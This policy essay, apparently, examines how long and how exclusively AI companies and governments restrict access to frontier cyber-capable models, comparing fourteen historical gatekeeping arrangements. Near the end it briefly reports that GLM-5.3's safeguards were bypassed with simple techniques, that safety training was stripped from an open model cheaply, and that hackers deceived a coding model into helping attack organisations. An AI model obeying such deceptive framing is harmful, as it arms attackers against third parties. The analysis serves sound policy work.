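The European Union also gives officials access to advanced models, but the EU AI Act sets out its AI Office's powers. Under Articles 91 and 92, the office can request information and documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts. RUSI considers this contrast with the US the central issue. The US and the EU both want to inspect powerful models, but in the EU a company can check the AI Office's request against a published law.

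Even with a published law, companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it regulates them, according to RUSI. The EU's code of practice also asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. The powers RUSI describes are for examining a model, which is less intrusive than helping to choose its first users.

Anthropic has called for something similar in the United States. While objecting to the June ban, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. The five senators also wanted a law, according to MeriTalk. Conner would let a president temporarily restrict a model but require disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

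Members of Congress have introduced several bills that address parts of this problem. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require more transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the wider problem.

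Republican leaders were in less of a hurry to legislate. On 29 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined Trump and several AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

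## Which design features kept the gate closed or opened it

The first table describes the design of fourteen arrangements, and the second gives their results. Fourteen cases are too few to show how often a feature works, especially since arrangements that lasted are better known, but they are enough to show how some safeguards failed.

| Arrangement | Stated end | Who could renew or end it | Who paid | How members got in | Could a rival do the job? | What was public |
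|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio licensing, 1927 | One year | Congress | Government | A licence for each station | No | Orders, hearings, yearly reports |
| Nuclear liability law, 1957 | Ten years | Congress | Reactor owners, with government backing at first | Compulsory for large reactors | In law yes, in practice no | The law and the size of the fund |
| UL in OSHA's rules, 1970s | None, then five years from 1988 | OSHA | Manufacturers | OSHA named two laboratories, then took applications | Yes | Entry rules and applications, from 1988 |
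| Recombinant DNA rules, 1976 | None, but yearly review | NIH | NIH | NIH appointed the committee | No | Proposals, comments and decisions, from 1978 |
| CERT/CC, 1988 | None | Government sponsors | Government, later also companies | Sponsors, vendors and trusted experts | Yes | Each flaw, after 45 days |
| CVE list, 1999 | End of each contract | CISA | US government | Approval by MITRE or another root | Only by building on CVE numbers | Records and board minutes, not the contract |
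| BIND early notice, 2001 | None | ISC | Members | Payment, or running root servers | No | Timetable and terms |
| Microsoft's early notice, 2008 | None | Microsoft | Microsoft | Published criteria, at Microsoft's discretion | No | Criteria and tiers |
| linux-distros, 2011 | None for the list, 14 days for each flaw | Openwall | Openwall | Published criteria, public applications | Yes | Criteria, applications, embargo lengths |
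| Meltdown group, 2017 | 9 January 2018 | Its members | Its members | Invitation | No | Nothing until the end |
| GPT-2, 2019 | None | OpenAI | OpenAI | Larger versions for everyone, in stages | Yes | Each version on release |
| Anthropic's restricted models, 2026 | None | Anthropic | Anthropic, then members | Selection, then applications | Partly | Criteria and some results |
| OpenAI's restricted models, 2026 | None | OpenAI | OpenAI, then members | Applications and invitations | Partly | Criteria |
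| US review of AI models, 2026 | None | The president | Government | Developers and officials choose together | No | The order, not the framework |

| Arrangement | Duration | Exclusivity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio licensing | Continues under the FCC | The only gate | Hearings, and appeals mainly on points of law |
| Nuclear liability law | Covers new reactors until 2065 | One liability pool | Congress and the courts |
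| UL in OSHA's rules | Special status ended by 1995 | More than ten laboratories by 1995 | Public comment on applications |
| Recombinant DNA rules | Most restrictions gone by 1981, trial reviews by 2019 | The only gate for grant holders | Anyone could propose a change |
| CERT/CC | Continues | Hundreds of other teams | People reporting flaws could go elsewhere |
| CVE list | Continues | One list | Advisory board cannot see the contract |
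| BIND early notice | Continues | The only source of its kind | ISC decides |
| Microsoft's early notice | Continues | The only source of its kind | Microsoft decides |
| linux-distros | Continues | Other channels exist | Outsiders can check its record |
| Meltdown group | 216 days | The only group | None until it ended |
| GPT-2 | Nine months | Outsiders made a copy | OpenAI decided |
| Anthropic's restricted models | Closed group ended after six months, vetting continues | Rivals exist | No appeal |
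| OpenAI's restricted models | Vetting continues | Rivals exist | No appeal |
| US review of AI models | Continues | Disputed | Framework is secret |

### Expiry dates

Five of the arrangements had a stated end. Four outlasted it, and the fifth, the Meltdown group, finished six days early only because outsiders had started to work out the secret. The renewals are not surprising, because the agencies that decided on them would have hurt themselves by letting the arrangements lapse. OSHA needed laboratories to approve equipment under its own rules, and CISA uses CVE numbers in its own warnings.

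The deadlines did change some terms. Reactor owners accepted much larger charges when Congress renewed the nuclear law in 1975 and 1988. That deadline came about once a decade and didn't threaten reactors that already had cover. The radio commission's deadline came every year and threatened its whole licensing role, but mostly left it short of staff.

The biologists' pause of 1974 ended on schedule. It was tied to a meeting a few months away, and many of the people who could have extended it wanted to get back to their experiments. An end date is probably most believable when the restriction also hurts the people who decide whether to renew it. Anthropic and OpenAI only partly fit this description, because they lose sales by withholding a model from the public but can still charge selected customers for it.

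### What an abrupt expiry costs

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows what can go wrong when a deadline does take effect. The Act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the government, provided they first remove personal information. Congress gave the Act a ten-year term partly because of privacy concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) and CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026).

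The Act expired on 30 September 2025, as the government was shutting down. The Department of Homeland Security said it would keep its sharing platform running (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins*, 2025), but companies had lost their legal protection for using it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) told clients to check at once whether they could still share information.

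The first lapse lasted six weeks. A stopgap law then revived the Act until the end of January 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. The next extension, signed on 3 February, ran to 30 September and covered the earlier gaps retroactively, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another stopgap moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). After ten years with a single deadline, the Act had four in less than fifteen months.

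The lapses slowed information sharing but did not cause it to collapse, according to CNAS, a national-security think tank. A security chief at the health industry's information-sharing group reported that companies were less willing to tell the government about threats, and the software industry's trade group said companies were consulting lawyers more often before sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If so, the lapses hurt newcomers more than established members.

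The lapses were short, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protection. A longer lapse might do much more harm. The Congressional Research Service warned that private exchanges of threat information, and the market for security services between companies, "may collapse" without the Act.

The deadline mostly gave leverage to Senator Rand Paul, whose complaint was largely about the agency CISA, not the Act that shares its initials. It did not lead to the better-informed second look that Gersen hopes for. A House committee had voted unanimously to renew the Act through 2035, and a long renewal had supporters from both parties in the Senate. But Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, would not support one without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts.

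The dispute was still unresolved in early November 2026. Thirty-five business groups had just asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill included one, but the Senate version did not. Starks noted that a change in committee leadership could alter the Act's prospects in 2027, but the current deadline comes first.

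CNAS calls the result "the worst of both worlds", with repeated lapses and no useful reform, and would prefer to make the Act permanent. Daniel would renew it for a medium term to give Congress time to update it for AI. The nuclear law kept existing reactors covered whenever it lapsed. Congress could similarly let companies already sharing information keep their protection for a year after a lapse, though this wouldn't protect newcomers.

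The effect of a deadline also depends on what happens if nobody acts. When the 2015 Act lapses, everybody loses a protection, but if a company's exclusive access to an AI model lapsed, everybody else could gain access. That would hurt the insiders, who are much better placed to lobby for an extension, and it might expose the public to a new danger if the model really was unsafe to release.

### Caps on each head start

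The linux-distros list has no end date, yet it harms outsiders much less than the Meltdown group did. Vendors outside the list usually hear of a flaw about a week after members do, and the rules limit the delay to 14 days. Smaller cloud companies waited seven months to hear about Meltdown. Limiting each delay helped outsiders more than limiting the life of the group would have.

Time limits on secrecy can fail too. CERT/CC set a 45-day limit, but an industry alliance soon sold its members early access during those 45 days. Several linux-distros embargoes also overran their limit in 2026. Outsiders know this only because Openwall publishes the length of each embargo.

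None of the AI programmes has such a cap, and the June order sets none for trusted partners.

### Entry rules and appeals

Published criteria did little to help MET while OSHA left them unused. Other laboratories could be admitted only after a court deadline pushed OSHA to issue rules that it then applied.

A right of appeal mainly helps those who can afford to use it. Radio stations could challenge the commission in court, but a college station with no lawyer might have struggled just to defend its licence at repeated hearings. Appeals also could not create more channels.

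Microsoft and Anthropic publish much of what they look for but keep the final decision to themselves. An applicant can therefore learn which documents to send but cannot make anyone else review a bad decision. Openwall has no formal appeal, but it does better because applicants make their case on a public mailing list and other people can object to a refusal.

### Providers that can replace each other

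Having several providers did more than any other feature to keep one body from becoming the only gatekeeper. Computer emergency teams could copy CERT/CC without its consent, and hundreds did. Electrical laboratories cut prices and waiting times after OSHA opened the market, although UL kept most of the business. Customers can evidently benefit from being able to switch providers even if few do.

Legal permission to compete is not enough, however. The nuclear law has never required owners to buy from one pool, but there are too few reactors to support a second. UL's competitors often test to standards that UL wrote, and the alternatives to CVE reuse its numbers, so part of each service remains concentrated despite the competition.

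In AI, a rival appeared within three months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by late June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. A company that Anthropic rejected could therefore try OpenAI. But both companies restrict their higher tiers to organisations, so independent researchers are excluded from both. The US government also delayed or withdrew both companies' models in the same month.

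### Who pays

A body's source of funding does little to explain how long it lasts, since government agencies, clubs funded by members' fees and volunteer projects have all survived for decades. Funding has more effect on accountability. ISC warns its paying customers before it warns most of the people who package BIND. UL charged manufacturers whether their products passed or failed, which reduced the temptation to approve bad ones.

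Separate funding did not prevent conflicts of interest. The radio commission took no money from broadcasters, yet it hired a lawyer who had recently represented several of them. CVE got more secure funding in 2026 under a contract that its own board cannot read. An independent body for AI access would need secure funding that the AI companies didn't control, on terms that outsiders could see.

### Rules for relaxing control

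NIH's recombinant DNA rules are the only case in the table with a regular procedure for loosening restrictions. Outsiders could start that procedure, and within about five years of issuing the rules, NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA work from them.

But most of the people who could loosen the rules wanted to, and politics may have influenced the choice of safety tests. The committee also outlasted most of the restrictions because it found a new task in gene therapy.

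A similar procedure for AI would depend on tests that outsiders could trust. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get days to test a model when they need weeks. Two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also usually see only the model's answers, so they may miss a dangerous ability that a different method would reveal.

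The paper proposes three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, they can only question the model and read its answers. The middle level adds access to some of the model's internal workings, and the highest adds full technical access and comprehensive information about how the company built and tested the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest the highest level might suit release decisions that depend on test results. Those would include a decision to end restricted access. This level of access could expose trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, though they think contracts and secure testing systems can probably manage those risks.

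### When the reason for exclusive access runs out

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by arguing that defenders needed a head start before attackers got similar models. That argument weakens once attackers can use a comparable model without being vetted. An open or badly protected model would give them that access, but a model from another company that vets its customers, such as OpenAI, would not.

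Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026. The first two rows below are estimates of when a comparable model should appear, and the third gives an actual release.

| Basis | Counted from | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months | 2 June 2026 | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months | 7 April 2026 | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
| Release of GLM-5.3 for download | | Late August 2026 |

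The middle row uses an October estimate from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. It compares the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on a combined cybersecurity score. Other estimates of the lag are a little shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, matched an open model released in June with a closed one from February.

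Anthropic later published evidence that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived sooner than it forecast. On 29 September, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working attack code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If late August is the right date, the head start lasted less than five months.

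Epoch AI's estimate suggests a somewhat later date. If it counts back from GLM-5.3's release, the model ranked with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The disagreement may come from the choice of test, since a model can be behind on average but match the leader at the most important task. The reverse can happen too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July test in which the open model Kimi K3 beat every earlier open model at attacking a browser component but never achieved the most serious result, full control over what code runs. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of 41 tasks.

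A company should say in advance which ability justifies a restriction and which test would show that others have it. For Mythos Preview, that ability might have been building a complete attack on up-to-date software without help. A general benchmark score would be easier to track, but using it could end the restriction too early or too late.

A comparable open model weakens the case for a restriction without removing it. Suppose 1,000 criminals would misuse Mythos if they could, and 900 of them can do nearly as well with GLM-5.3. Keeping Mythos restricted now stops only the other 100, a tenth of the original benefit. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, so they also lose less by being refused Mythos. But a bank or hospital may not want to run a Chinese model, and a criminal is less likely to care, so the restriction may now hinder defenders more than attackers.

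A longer head start would not have solved the main problem either. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in early November. Adding people to write and check patches would probably have helped more than keeping the model from other defenders for longer.

### Each new model restarts the clock

By the time outsiders catch up with one restricted model, the company usually has a better one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview. If open models lag by as much as Epoch AI estimates, one would match Mythos 5 between 9 December 2026 and 9 January 2027, but Anthropic has already moved on to Mythos 5.2.

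Suppose a company releases a stronger model every two months and restricts each one for exactly six.

| Month | New model | Models under restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 2 | B | A, B |
| 4 | C | A, B, C |
| 6 | D | B, C, D |
| 8 | E | C, D, E |

Every restriction ends on time, yet from the fourth month onwards the company always has three restricted models. It always needs staff to vet applicants, and outsiders are always six months behind. There would be periods with no restricted models only if the company released new models more than six months apart. If it released one every eight months, nothing would be restricted for two months out of every eight.

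It is unclear whether the real lag between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. AISI found a shrinking gap in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap across all abilities of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For open models to match everything behind the gate, closed models would have to come out more slowly, or open ones would have to catch up much faster.

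The linux-distros list works similarly, since each new flaw starts a new embargo and outsiders are always about a week behind. People put up with this partly because the delay is short and the rules are public. A six-month delay in access to a powerful model is much more serious, because insiders can use that time to build products and win customers as well as to fix their own software.

Anthropic's verification programme makes the problem worse because it covers "new models moving forward", so each new model is included by default. Every release therefore gives the programme a new task, which the recombinant DNA committee needed in order to continue.

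A better rule would treat each restriction separately. The company would publish the ability it was worried about, the test for it and a maximum period, such as three months. The restriction would end earlier if a freely available model passed the test. To extend it, the company would have to publish its reasons and get the agreement of someone outside the company. The gatekeeper might still last indefinitely, but it would have to justify restricting each model, and outsiders would know the longest they could have to wait.

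Such a rule could fail if a company chose a test so hard that no open model would pass it for years, or if the outside body routinely extended every restriction, much as OSHA did with UL's temporary status. Independent testers such as AISI and CAISI could reduce the first problem, since they already compare open and closed models. The second is harder to prevent, because an official who ends a restriction too early is likely to get more blame than one who lets it continue.

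### A restriction that did end

Z.ai set a deadline for releasing GLM-5.3 and kept to it. On 14 August it said it would withhold the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners would get access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then let anyone download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these "temporary guardrails" with OpenAI's and Anthropic's "permanent approach".

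This is the best result of any AI programme in 2026 by duration and exclusivity, but it may also be the most dangerous. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open models are unsafe, but Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could be useful to attackers. Epoch AI gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

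According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly blamed it for a serious attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because attackers have little reason to reveal which model they used and victims may take months to notice a break-in. Z.ai can't withdraw the model if the evidence gets worse.

### Proposals for tiered access

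Some critics think the debate over tiers is already out of date. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have caught up enough that nobody can restrict strong hacking abilities to well-meaning users. This is a good argument against long restrictions on older models, but a weaker one against restricting a new model for its first few months, when a head start can still help.

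Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a permanent three-tier system. Anyone could use and download limited models meant for learning. Users would have to register for more capable research models, with stricter checks as the models became more powerful. Only vetted organisations could use models at or near the frontier, and nobody could download them. Independent bodies, rather than developers, would publish the criteria and assign models to tiers.

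This proposal does well on published rules and on separating the gatekeeper from the seller, but less well on relaxing control. A model goes into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, autonomy, the areas where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. If a regulator kept a fixed threshold for the computing power used in training, an old model could stay restricted after better ones were free to download. The top tier would never be empty, because it covers whatever is near the frontier.

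An independent body could also become the only gate. Toh and Jain want an international body to publish a common standard for AI access, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. If that body also decided who got access, a company it rejected would have nowhere else to apply. The electrical laboratories suggest a better division, with one body setting the criteria and several others checking applicants against them. The criteria would bind only the countries that accepted them, so a company elsewhere could still publish a frontier model, as Z.ai nearly did.

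Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned with countries that depend on American or Chinese models. They point out that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June. They suggest negotiating guarantees of access, keeping open models as a backup and sharing resources within a region. A guarantee would give allies something to appeal to, though the producing government might still break it in an emergency. An open model is a real alternative because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that it is more politically exposed than people assume.

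Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposes clearer antitrust protection for AI companies that work together on safety. This could help them share warnings about dangerous models, but it might also protect a closed group from legal challenge. That risk is greater when outsiders can't see what members share. Felstead notes that very little is public about how members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, exchange information. Protection should therefore depend on companies publishing what kinds of information they exchange and who receives it.

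### Arming attackers and gaming the rules

Any proposal to widen access must address the risk that it will help attackers more than defenders. Toh and Jain cite research in which people removed the safety training from an open model for less than $200. A developer cannot cut off abusers who have their own copies, which is a strong reason to distinguish between letting more people use a hosted model and letting anyone download it. Anthropic could end exclusive access to Mythos and still cut off abusers if it kept the model hosted.

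Published entry rules create a different risk, because an attacker can study them and prepare a convincing application. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese government got the company's coding model to help attack about thirty organisations by falsely telling it that they were running defensive security tests. A similar lie on an application might fool a reviewer. The boiler dispute also shows that people can exploit a fair procedure, since McDonnell & Miller's executive knew how to word a question to get the answer he wanted.

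Publishing requirements that are hard to fake is safer than keeping the rules secret. Secret rules keep honest applicants from learning what to prove, and a determined attacker can still find out what works by applying several times. Openwall asks for a year of public security fixes, so even an attacker who knows the requirement has to spend a year fixing flaws. A company can keep its methods for detecting misuse secret, since applicants don't need to know them.

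Requirements that are hard to fake are also hard for newcomers to meet. A new security firm may have good staff but no year of public work, and waiting a year for access to a model that lasts a few months is the same as being refused. The AI company could instead admit new firms with tighter limits. For example, it could let them use the model only to scan their own code and have an employee review unusual requests. This would cost the company more for each new firm, so a company that set its own entry rules would have a reason not to do it.
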